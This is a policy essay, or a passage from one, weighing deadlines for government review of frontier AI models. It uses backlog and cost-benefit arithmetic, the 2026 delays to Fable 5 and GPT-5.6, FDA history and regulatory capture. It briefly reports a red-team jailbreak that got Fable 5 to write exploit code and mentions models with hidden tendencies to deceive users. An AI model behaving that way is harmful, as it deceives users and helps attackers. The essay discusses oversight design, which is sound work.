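The obsolescence argument is much stronger if some rivals do not have to wait. A foreign developer might publish its weights without submitting them for review, or a small firm might fall below the threshold for testing. If a closed model has a four-month lead over open-weight ones and spends three of those months in review, it reaches the market with a one-month lead. Customers may then see little reason to pay for it.

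Exemptions for minor updates can have a similar effect. One company might submit a major new model and wait for approval, while a competitor catches up through a series of small improvements that do not require review. A rule that compares each update with the last fully tested model, as suggested earlier, would limit this.

Differences in review time can also change the order in which models are released. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, and Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July. If a regulator had taken 60 days to review GPT-5.6 and 30 to review Opus 5, Opus 5 would have come out 15 days before GPT-5.6 instead of 15 days after it. A 60-day maximum would not have prevented this, because both reviews would have met it. A fixed waiting period would preserve the order, but it would delay models that passed their tests early. Most developers would probably accept some reordering in exchange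 for faster decisions, provided the regulator did not consistently take longer to review the same companies' models.

A review can also last longer than the time between a developer's own models. A 90-day review would have been longer than five of the six gaps between OpenAI's flagship models, and a 30-day review would have been longer than only one. With 90-day reviews, OpenAI would have had GPT-5.5 ready while it was still waiting for permission to sell GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 would still have gone on sale 50 days before GPT-5.5, but OpenAI might reasonably have abandoned it. If developers abandoned models this way, they would release fewer of them, with a bigger jump in ability each time, and the public would have fewer chances to discover problems while they were still small.

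The tests themselves can become outdated. In the United States, the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the usual steps take 190 days in total. The agency would have to repeat them whenever new safety requirements called for new questions.

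OpenAI released four flagship models in the 190 days from 5 March 2026. A regulator could meet a 30-day deadline for all four and still be asking questions designed for the first. The paper recommends that Congress exempt AI licensing from this procedure. The Act already excludes product samples and facts that an agency's employees observe directly. These exclusions may cover model testing, but probably not a standard questionnaire about the developer's safeguards.

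### What a backlog does to the deadline

Even a short review can turn into a long wait if models arrive faster than the testers can deal with them. If the testers are always busy, then:

models waiting = (submissions per month − teams ÷ months per review) × months elapsed

Suppose developers submit 2.5 models a month, and the regulator has two teams that each take a month per review. After a year, developers have submitted 30 models and the teams have reviewed 24, so six are waiting. A model submitted then waits three months for a team and another month for its review. The total of four months equals the average lead over open-weight models. If nothing changes, 12 models are waiting after two years, and the next one submitted waits six months for its review to start.

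Nobody knows how many submissions a real law would produce, since this depends on which models it covers. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted one flagship release from the major developers every 14 days in 2025 and every eight days in 2026, or about 2.2 and 3.8 a month. The assumed 2.5 is therefore low for 2026. At 3.8 a month, two teams would have about 22 models waiting after a year, and the next one submitted would wait almost 11 months for its review to begin.

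Small changes in capacity make a large difference. With 2.5 submissions a month, adding a third team or shortening each review to less than 24 days would stop the backlog from growing. A deadline without enough staff is risky because the testers would have to miss it or cut the tests short, and the official incentives described above would push them towards missing it.

Spare capacity matters too, because developers tend to release models in clusters. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. From 22 to 29 September, Anthropic and OpenAI made four more launches between them. If a law had required a 30-day review for all seven, three review teams would have been busy with the first three until October. The last of the seven would have waited about a month for its review to begin, even though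 three teams can handle the average monthly number in Segreto's 2025 count.

If the deadline started only when a review team became free, the regulator could report that it finished every review in 30 days even though developers waited four months.

### Weighing the delay against the harm

A delay can still be worth its cost if the review prevents a disaster. It pays on average when:

probability of a severe flaw × harm × share averted > monthly benefit × months of delay

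The harm is what the flaw would cause if the model were released without a review. The share averted is the part of that harm the review would prevent, allowing for the chance that testers miss the flaw or that the developer can't fully repair it. The months of delay should include only time the review adds, excluding any weeks the developer had already planned to spend on its own tests.

In a hypothetical case, releasing a model is worth $500 million a month to the public, and a one-month review would avert half the harm from a flaw that could cost $50 billion. The delay costs $500 million and catching the flaw would save $25 billion, so the review breaks even if the probability of the flaw is 0.5 ÷ 25, or 2%. The break-even probability would be 20% if the harm were $5 billion, and 0.02% if it were $5 trillion.

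The break-even probability also depends on whether a rival already sells an equally good model. If one does, customers can use it during the delay and so lose less, which lowers the break-even probability. But an attacker may be able to use it too, in which case the delay prevents less harm and the break-even probability rises.

| Illustrative case | Monthly benefit lost | Share of harm averted | Break-even probability |
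|---|---|---|---|
| No equal model exists | $500 million | 50% | 2% |
| Rivals have an equal model without the flaw | $100 million | 50% | 0.4% |
| Rivals have an equal model that is just as dangerous | $100 million | 5% | 4% |
| Only attackers can get an equal model | $500 million | 5% | 20% |

The second case might involve a hidden tendency to deceive users, or safeguards that are unusually easy to bypass. Delay then has few downsides and prevents most of the harm. In the third case, the danger comes from an ability that both models have, such as skill at hacking, so holding one back achieves little. The fourth case is the worst for a regulator, because criminals might use a stolen model or one published abroad while hospitals and banks wait for a version they can use legally.

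It is hard to know which case applies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this problem for open-weight releases and separates three things that people often confuse: how far apart two models' release dates are, how long a particular group needs to get an adequate substitute, and when anyone actually carries out an attack or installs a defence. Researchers have some data on the first, but they have not measured how quickly sophisticated attackers find a substitute, or how long defenders need to get one and turn it into working protection. Estimating the harm averted from the average gap between open and closed models therefore requires a large assumption.

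Some evidence suggests that defenders can make good use of a delay. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The number of disclosures does not measure how many attacks defenders prevented. The benefit also came from letting Anthropic's selected partners use Mythos while the public waited, so a review during which nobody could use it would not have helped defenders.

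The probability of a severe flaw is just as uncertain. Carpenter notes that drug regulators usually know which side effects to look for, such as liver damage, and have good statistical models of how often they occur. For frontier AI, there may be no sound basis for choosing between a probability of 0.1% and one of 5%. A lawmaker can still work out the break-even probability for a proposed delay and judge whether a risk that large is believable given the evidence.

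A 2% threshold is also more demanding than it may look. If 30 models a year each had to clear it, the rule would break even only if developers submitted an average of 0.6 severely flawed models a year, or one every 20 months. The required rate is probably lower, because people can use one model in place of another, so the public would not lose the full $500 million on each. Even so, making every model wait is hard to justify unless severe flaws are fairly common or the possible harm is far above $50 billion. A wait is easier to justify if it applies only to models flagged by the short screen suggested earlier.

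The same method can help to choose between a 30-day and a 90-day deadline. On the illustrative figures, the extra two months cost $1 billion, so the longer review has to avert at least that much additional harm. If the chance of a severe flaw is 10%, the longer review must raise the share of harm averted by at least 20 percentage points, say from 50% to 70%. If the chance is 5%, the required increase is 40 points. At 2% it is 100 points, which is impossible when the shorter review already averts half the harm. A 30-day limit is therefore a more sensible starting point for most models, with a longer one for those that give testers a specific reason to worry.

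## Checking the deadline against past delays

The case for a 30-day limit has so far rested mostly on arithmetic, but we can also check it against real reviews. The US government delayed two frontier models in the summer of 2026, and outsiders can date both delays almost to the day. American drug regulators have had review deadlines since 1938 and have often missed them.

### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

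President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. In the classified process, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access, and work with officials to choose which trusted partners get the model early.

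The government's access can begin up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many reports, including PBS's, instead count the 30 days back from public release. If a developer gives the government the full 30 days and then gives trusted partners a two-week preview, the public gets the model 44 days after the government did.

The government may hold a model for at most 30 days before its release, but the order doesn't require any official to reach a decision by the last day, and it gives nobody the power to stop the release.

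One clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right in court. Under another, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than a bar on licensing, which is how a White House official later described it. Agencies cannot cite the section as their authority for a licensing scheme, but they keep their other powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

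The Next Web reported that an earlier draft of the order required a 90-day review and gave the government formal authority to evaluate models, and that the pro-industry faction in the White House got both removed. Trump declined to sign one version on 21 May. According to PBS, the final order's 30-day period was shorter than some in the industry had expected, and a longer one might have looked too burdensome. These accounts suggest that the 30-day period was a political compromise, not an estimate of how long any particular test takes.

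### Fable 5, offline for 19 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cyber work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

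The rest of the chronology comes mainly from the same statement and from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

- 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time: Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Unable to check nationality, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.
- The following two weeks: Anthropic, the government and Amazon went through a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, to stop the technique.
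- 26 June: the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed off.
- 30 June: the Commerce Department withdrew the controls.
- 1 July: Anthropic restored access to Fable 5.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that the jailbreak was minor. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

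If that is right, the 19 days produced a narrow repair and more false alarms. But Anthropic is describing a dispute over its own product, and is also the source for CAISI's opinion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter withdrawing the controls, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers instead to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. The word "now" suggests that officials thought the risk had changed.

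The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on two powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and one over exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had consistently held that using software remotely, without receiving a copy of the technology, was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it authority over remote access. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

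The government had already tested Fable 5 when officials who were not involved in the testing suspended it. This complicates the design of a testing regime, because even a firm review deadline gives a developer little certainty unless the result binds the rest of the government.

There was also no agreement on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic protested that the standard applied to Fable 5 would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to everyone. It has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the jailbreak would have scored close to zero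 on the first measure. An agreed scale could have shortened the argument in June, although companies that sell AI models have an interest in a lenient one.

### GPT-5.6, in preview for 13 days

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on Friday 26 June, and had already shown the government the model's capabilities and its launch plans. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked OpenAI to restrict the model to government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch.

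OpenAI agreed to the request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations got the preview, compared with roughly 100 companies and agencies that the government allowed to use Mythos 5 the same day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. The company agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks.

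Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, reports that CAISI tested the model during the preview and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. It also reports that a source told Axios on Tuesday 7 July that the administration had given the "green light", and that OpenAI announced late that night that the public launch would be on Thursday. GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, 13 days later than OpenAI had intended.

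It is harder to say what the 13 days achieved. On launch day, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration, but he did not detail them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). By 26 June, OpenAI had already tested the model extensively, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. In its tests, the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. Without a published account, an outsider cannot tell whether the changes fixed something important that OpenAI had missed or were small concessions to get the model released.

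The 13-day launch delay also understates the length of the review, because officials had seen something of GPT-5.6 before 26 June. The date they first got access is not public, so the review's full length is unknown.

### Whether rivals overtook them

Apparently neither model went out of date while it waited. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, OpenAI's newest public flagship was still GPT-5.5, from April. GPT-5.6 came closer to going out of date, because Fable 5 returned partway through GPT-5.6's preview. For eight days customers could buy Anthropic's newest model but not OpenAI's. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) predicted that the launch would intensify competition with the relaunched Fable 5, which suggests that GPT-5.6 was still competitive.

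Both companies were lucky that the government delayed their main rival at about the same time. The 19-day suspension would have hurt Anthropic more if GPT-5.6 had launched on schedule. The delays took up a noticeable part of each model's time at the top of its maker's range: 19 of the 84 days before Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5, and 13 of the 69 days between GPT-5.6's planned launch and the arrival of GPT-6 Astra. Customers could still use the previous models throughout, since the June order did not affect Anthropic's other products.

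### The framework nobody may photograph

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but declined to publish it. The benchmarks and the threshold for covered models are classified. The framework itself is not (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026), but an official told Axios that this did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft.

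At a meeting on 4 August, officials showed the final version to staff from selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reports that the companies are now working largely from memory, and that the framework has no process for them to report publicly on incidents that a model causes before release.

Outsiders know about the contents through people who attended or heard about the meeting. Two of the provisions reported in Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) affect timing. Employees would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review, and it would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they plan to release.

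Asking for a near-final model makes sense because testers then examine what the public will get, but the review can't begin until the developer has almost finished. If officials accepted an early version, they could do much of their testing while the developer was still refining the model, and the review might add only a few days. With a near-final version, most of the 30 days are added to the developer's schedule, unless the developer's final safety checks take as long. Limits on staff access could add more time if they stop the developer's engineers from repairing the model during the review. The reports do not make clear whether the limits apply to those engineers.

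Several officials from different parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. This has an understandable appeal after the Fable 5 episode, since an official who joined the review would be less likely to overturn it later. But a review can also drag on more easily when nobody is responsible for ending it.

The framework covers only closed models, as three people familiar with the policy confirmed (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). A closed model might therefore spend a month in review while a competitor releases an open-weight model immediately.

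More than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preview had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

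UK AISI also tests American models before release. If American officials insisted on seeing each model first, the British tests would have to wait, and a developer that wanted both would have a longer delay or a shorter British review. UK AISI has apparently not been denied access before release, since it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before that model came out.

### Is it licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. On this view, the export controls on Fable 5 showed every developer what could happen to a company that displeased the government, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a "voluntary" limit on GPT-5.6. Conner wrote both this article and the later list of open questions, so they represent one expert's view.

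The White House rejects this. The official who spoke to Axios in July said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

Conner has the stronger argument about GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted an open launch, held back when officials asked it to, and announced the launch on the day it reportedly got the go-ahead. That is de facto licensing in the ordinary sense, regardless of what the order provides. Whether the practice has continued is less clear, because the only later case with any public detail has a second explanation.

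### GPT-6 Astra and the models after it

On 7 August, Altman announced that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because of its cyber capabilities, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be ‘Generally Available’* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that the model might reach "Critical", the level in its safety policy at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that on 2 September Altman called the government's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

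27 days passed between Altman's announcement and the first release. OpenAI used at least some of that time for its own safety work, and its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, does not mention the government's review. The review may have delayed the release by weeks or not at all. There also seems to be no public figure for any delay to Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4.

| Model | Start of the wait | End of the wait | Days | Cause |
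|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (selected US organisations) | 12 June | 26 June | 14 | Export controls |
| Fable 5 | 12 June, three days after release | 1 July | 19 | Export controls |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, the planned launch | 9 July | 13 | White House request |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August, when Altman spoke of extra precautions | 3 September | 27 | OpenAI's own safety work; the government's share is unknown |

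All of these waits are shorter than 30 days, which mildly supports a 30-day limit, but they are a poor guide to how long waits would be under a law. The government handled only a few prominent models, and for two of them the developer's experts were available and senior officials wanted to settle the matter. A regulator with seven submissions in September could not give each one that much attention.

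### Drug deadlines before 1992

Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 a firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was not satisfied with the evidence that it was safe. Each time the 60 days were about to run out, she declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The firm was still waiting in late 1961, when doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects.

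If the agency had let the deadline pass without acting, thalidomide would have gone on sale across the United States. This is the best argument against a rule that approves a product automatically when the reviewer is late. Kelsey was right to avoid the deadline by asking for more information, but she also showed how easily a reviewer can do so. An AI regulator with the same freedom could request more information about every model, and its official review time would still look short.

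Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962 and gave the FDA 180 days to decide on each new drug. The agency regularly missed that limit because Congress had not funded enough reviewers, and by the late 1980s a decision typically took more than two years.

### The bargain of 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 changed this by having drug companies pay fees, which the FDA used to hire reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on most applications by a set date. It now aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications, which are for drugs that offer a major advance, within six. For novel drugs, the count begins after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so companies wait about 12 months for a standard decision and eight for a priority one. The FDA can meet the goal by approving the drug or by sending the company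 a letter explaining why it will not, and the drug stays off the market while a late decision is pending.

The US General Accounting Office (2002), in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities*, found that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was 3.1% for drugs approved in the eight years before the law took effect and 3.5% for those approved in the eight years after. Withdrawals are rare enough that a difference this small could easily be chance.

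The 180-day limit failed for three decades, while the later deadline worked once the agency had the staff to meet it. This suggests that a deadline for approving AI models would also depend on adequate staffing. However, the fees also make a regulator depend on the firms it regulates.

### What slow approval cost

Critics of the FDA most often cite beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure. The FDA was slow to approve the beta blocker propranolol, and slower still to approve beta blockers for preventing deaths after a heart attack. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell, who popularised the term "drug lag", estimated that one beta blocker, practolol, could have saved about 10,000 American lives a year. At that rate, several years of delay led to more deaths than almost any drug disaster.

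People who use the estimate seldom mention a weakness in it, which is that practolol seriously damaged the eyes and abdomen of some patients. Its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. American caution thus kept out a drug that would have saved many people and badly injured others. Safer beta blockers existed, though, and might have given the same protection.

The length of the delay also depends on when convincing evidence became available. A large Norwegian trial of another beta blocker, timolol, appeared in April 1981. Among roughly 1,900 heart attack survivors, 98 died in the timolol group and 152 in the placebo group. The FDA approved timolol for this use that November. The agency therefore took about seven months if one counts from the Norwegian trial, but six or seven years if one counts from the smaller and less certain European trials of the mid-1970s. Most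 of the disputed delay came from disagreement about how much evidence to require, which no deadline for reviewing an application would have resolved.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to account more fully for the effects of the user-fee law. They estimated that faster access to new drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Assuming the worst about drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew, they estimated that at most about 56,000 years of life were lost. The lowest estimate of the benefit is about two and a half times the highest estimate of the harm.

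That is good evidence that the FDA had been too slow. It is weaker evidence of how fast a regulator can safely go, because the wait fell from 27 months to 14, not from 90 days to 30.

### Approvals just before the deadline

A deadline can also change how carefully reviewers decide. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that after 1992 the FDA's approvals bunched up in the last weeks before a deadline. They then compared what happened once patients were taking drugs the agency approved in the two months before a deadline with what happened for drugs it approved at any other time.

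| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before the deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high. If companies withdrew 2% of drugs approved at other times, they would withdraw about 10% of those approved just before the deadline. The confidence intervals are very wide because so few drugs have serious problems. Across the first interval, the 10% figure would range from 2.6% to 36%.

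In a letter to the same journal, the FDA's Clark Nardinelli and colleagues challenged the data, including which drugs counted as approved just before a deadline, and reported that the association did not hold in the agency's own records. Carpenter and colleagues defended their conclusion. The dispute over classification is serious because, with samples this small, moving a few drugs from one group to the other can make a significant result appear or vanish.

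In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Jacqueline Chattopadhyay, Susan Moffitt and Clayton Nall again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline. One reason, suggested by evidence from the FDA's advisory committees, is that deadlines may cut short discussion late in a review, when the hardest questions are still open.

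Another possible explanation is that reviewers finish easy cases early. The drugs left near the deadline may then be riskier to begin with, and they might have caused as many problems if the agency had taken longer. This would only partly justify the deadline, because a regulator whose difficult cases are left until the end needs some way to give them more time.

The finding is suggestive and the mechanism is plausible, but I would not want a lawmaker to rely on the 5.5.

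A lawmaker can take the risk of a last-minute rush seriously without relying on the exact size of the effect. Under a 30-day limit, the rush would come in the fourth week, when testers are reading transcripts and deciding whether a worrying result is real.

### Where the drug comparison fits AI

In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine whether drug-style approval would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a licence that depends on the results. Hassabis's later stage and Sexton's proposal fit this definition fairly well. With both drugs and AI, the developer knows more about the product than anyone else.

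Besides the difficulty of putting a probability on unfamiliar harms, Carpenter and Ezell find several places where the comparison breaks down:

- A drug is a specific molecule, but it is hard to define the "product" when a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or build it into other software.

- A drug mostly harms the people who take it, whereas the damage from an AI model can spread to people who never used it.
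- One company is usually responsible for a drug. Responsibility for an AI system may be divided among the developer, the firms that adapt the model and the firms that run it.

Another difference, which may matter most for deadlines, is that AI testers have to produce much of their evidence during the review. The FDA's review period starts after the company has finished its trials, so reviewers spend their ten months studying existing evidence. If they are rushed, they read the same trials less carefully. Rushing an AI review also reduces the amount of evidence, because testers run fewer experiments. The drug record therefore probably understates what a regulator loses by shortening an AI review, unless developers hand over thorough test results at the start.

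A delay also hurts an AI developer more than a drug company, because a drug sells for far longer than a model. The FDA's experience supports funding reviewers properly and watching for rushed decisions just before the deadline, but it can't show that 30 days is the right deadline for AI.

### Registration in China

China is the only large country that already requires many AI services to register before they open to the public. Its rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to everyone on 31 August, 16 days after the rules took effect but 168 days after first showing it to invited users. Baidu was also improving the chatbot during those months, so it is unclear how much of the wait was due to the regulator.

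Better figures are hard to find. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of registered services with the date of each registration but not the date of application, so readers can't calculate how long a company waited. The assessment also focuses on whether a service produces politically forbidden content, so even reliable durations would be a poor guide to how long it takes to test a model for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

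## Choosing the tester and preventing regulatory capture

Fees from drug companies gave the FDA enough reviewers to meet its deadlines, but also made part of its budget depend on the industry. An AI regulator would have only a handful of companies to charge, and it would need their models, computers and engineers to run its tests. It would have to work closely with developers without starting to serve their interests.

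### What capture means

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation and shapes it to its own benefit, contrary to the common assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions of dollars to each established firm, so those firms will hire lobbyists and donate to campaigns to get it. The same rule may cost each customer a few dollars a year, and few customers will find out about it.

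Stigler argued that firms want barriers to new competitors and limits on substitutes for their products, among other things. As an example of a barrier, he noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not approved a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. His example of a substitute was margarine, which butter producers wanted to suppress. In AI, the equivalent of margarine would be open-weight models, which customers can run without paying the closed developers.

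The theory identifies a motive for capture, but a company may also support a rule that is good for the public. Daniel Carpenter, the scholar of drug approval, and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). A critic has to show that a rule departs from the public interest and that the industry intended and caused the departure.

Critics of AI testing use "regulatory capture" to describe three worries. Only large firms might be able to afford to comply with the rules, testers might depend on the firms they test, and officials might use approvals to reward friends and punish enemies. The last is not strictly capture by industry, because the government is abusing its own power.

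### Whether only large developers could afford it

The columnist Erick Erickson argues in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can easily absorb but start-ups cannot. Financial audits offer good evidence for this. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office studied what public companies paid their auditors after Congress tightened the rules. The smallest companies, worth $75 million or less, paid a median of $1.14 per $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents.

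Estimates for AI are scarce. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that companies selling AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a new quality-management system, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Testing a frontier model costs far more. There seems to be no comparable public estimate for frontier developers, so the table uses CAISI's annual budget of $15 million as a rough guide. It shows what share of a developer's money would go on compliance if it spent that much every year.

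| Developer | Yearly revenue or spending | $15 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Just over the FRONTIER Act's revenue line for outside audits | $5 billion revenue | 0.3% |
| Just over Anthropic's proposed spending line | $1 billion research spending | 1.5% |
| Just over Anthropic's proposed revenue line | $500 million revenue | 3% |
| Z.ai in 2025 | $105 million revenue | 14% |
| Hypothetical start-up | $20 million revenue | 75% |

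Waiting for compulsory approval may cost a small company more than the tests do. Anthropic could sell its other models while Fable 5 was offline, but a start-up with one product would have nothing new to sell and still have to pay its staff.

Accusations that the leading companies want this outcome grew in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had proposed that the major developers slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, replied that if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Erickson adds that Amodei asks for compulsory audits in the essay but does not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more because it grows with the harm a product does.

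Erickson expects that under an approval process tied to model size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and start-ups would not. The usual reply is that most proposals now in circulation exempt smaller developers. Under those proposals, a start-up below the threshold would not need approval or an audit, while its largest competitors would. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also don't behave like a cartel. Google and OpenAI signed the July letter defending open weights, and Anthropic refused.

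Exemptions work less well for a small company that catches up with the leaders. Hassabis proposes using benchmark scores to decide which models to test, so a firm the size of Z.ai would have to pay for the same tests as Google. That makes sense for safety, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's wealth, but the cost would fall on the kind of challenger that Stigler expected established firms to obstruct. A government could avoid this by testing small developers' models for free. A company whose revenue passes the threshold would also take on all the duties at once, though on the figures above they would cost only a few percent of its revenue.

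An exemption for small developers would not protect the start-ups that build on Meta's open weights. Meta is far too large to qualify, and a rule that blocked its weights would also hurt those start-ups. Erickson thinks Meta has the most to lose, because its open models compete with products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. A stricter test for open weights is still reasonable, since nobody can recall them after release. But it would start to look like protectionism, as limits on margarine did, if the regulator demanded more safety than the permanence of the release justifies or ignored equally dangerous closed models.

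In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout makes the broader argument that companies find a new AI-only regulator easier to control than existing law. She wants state attorneys general and private lawsuits to back up any federal agency, so that a company that captures the agency still faces enforcement. Age doesn't prevent capture, since the airline board was decades old and still protected the airlines, but her argument for a second enforcer is sound. The FRONTIER Act would weaken that protection by limiting state law.

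### Two testers who depended on the firms they tested

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities chose which agency would rate them and paid for the rating. If one agency was strict, a bank could go to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. The commission called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" and blamed flawed computer models, pressure from the banks that paid, the pursuit of market share, too few staff and weak public oversight.

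Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, warns that private AI testers could end up like the credit rating agencies, and would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories too, so payment by the tested firm does not always make a tester unreliable. One difference is that fire insurers backed the laboratory in its early years, and they would have paid for the fires that careless testing allowed. Rating agencies lost little money when bonds they had rated failed years later. The FRONTIER Act would make AI auditors more like the rating agencies, because developers would choose and pay them and the law would shield them from most lawsuits.

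The Federal Aviation Administration depended even more closely on Boeing. It let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on its behalf. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

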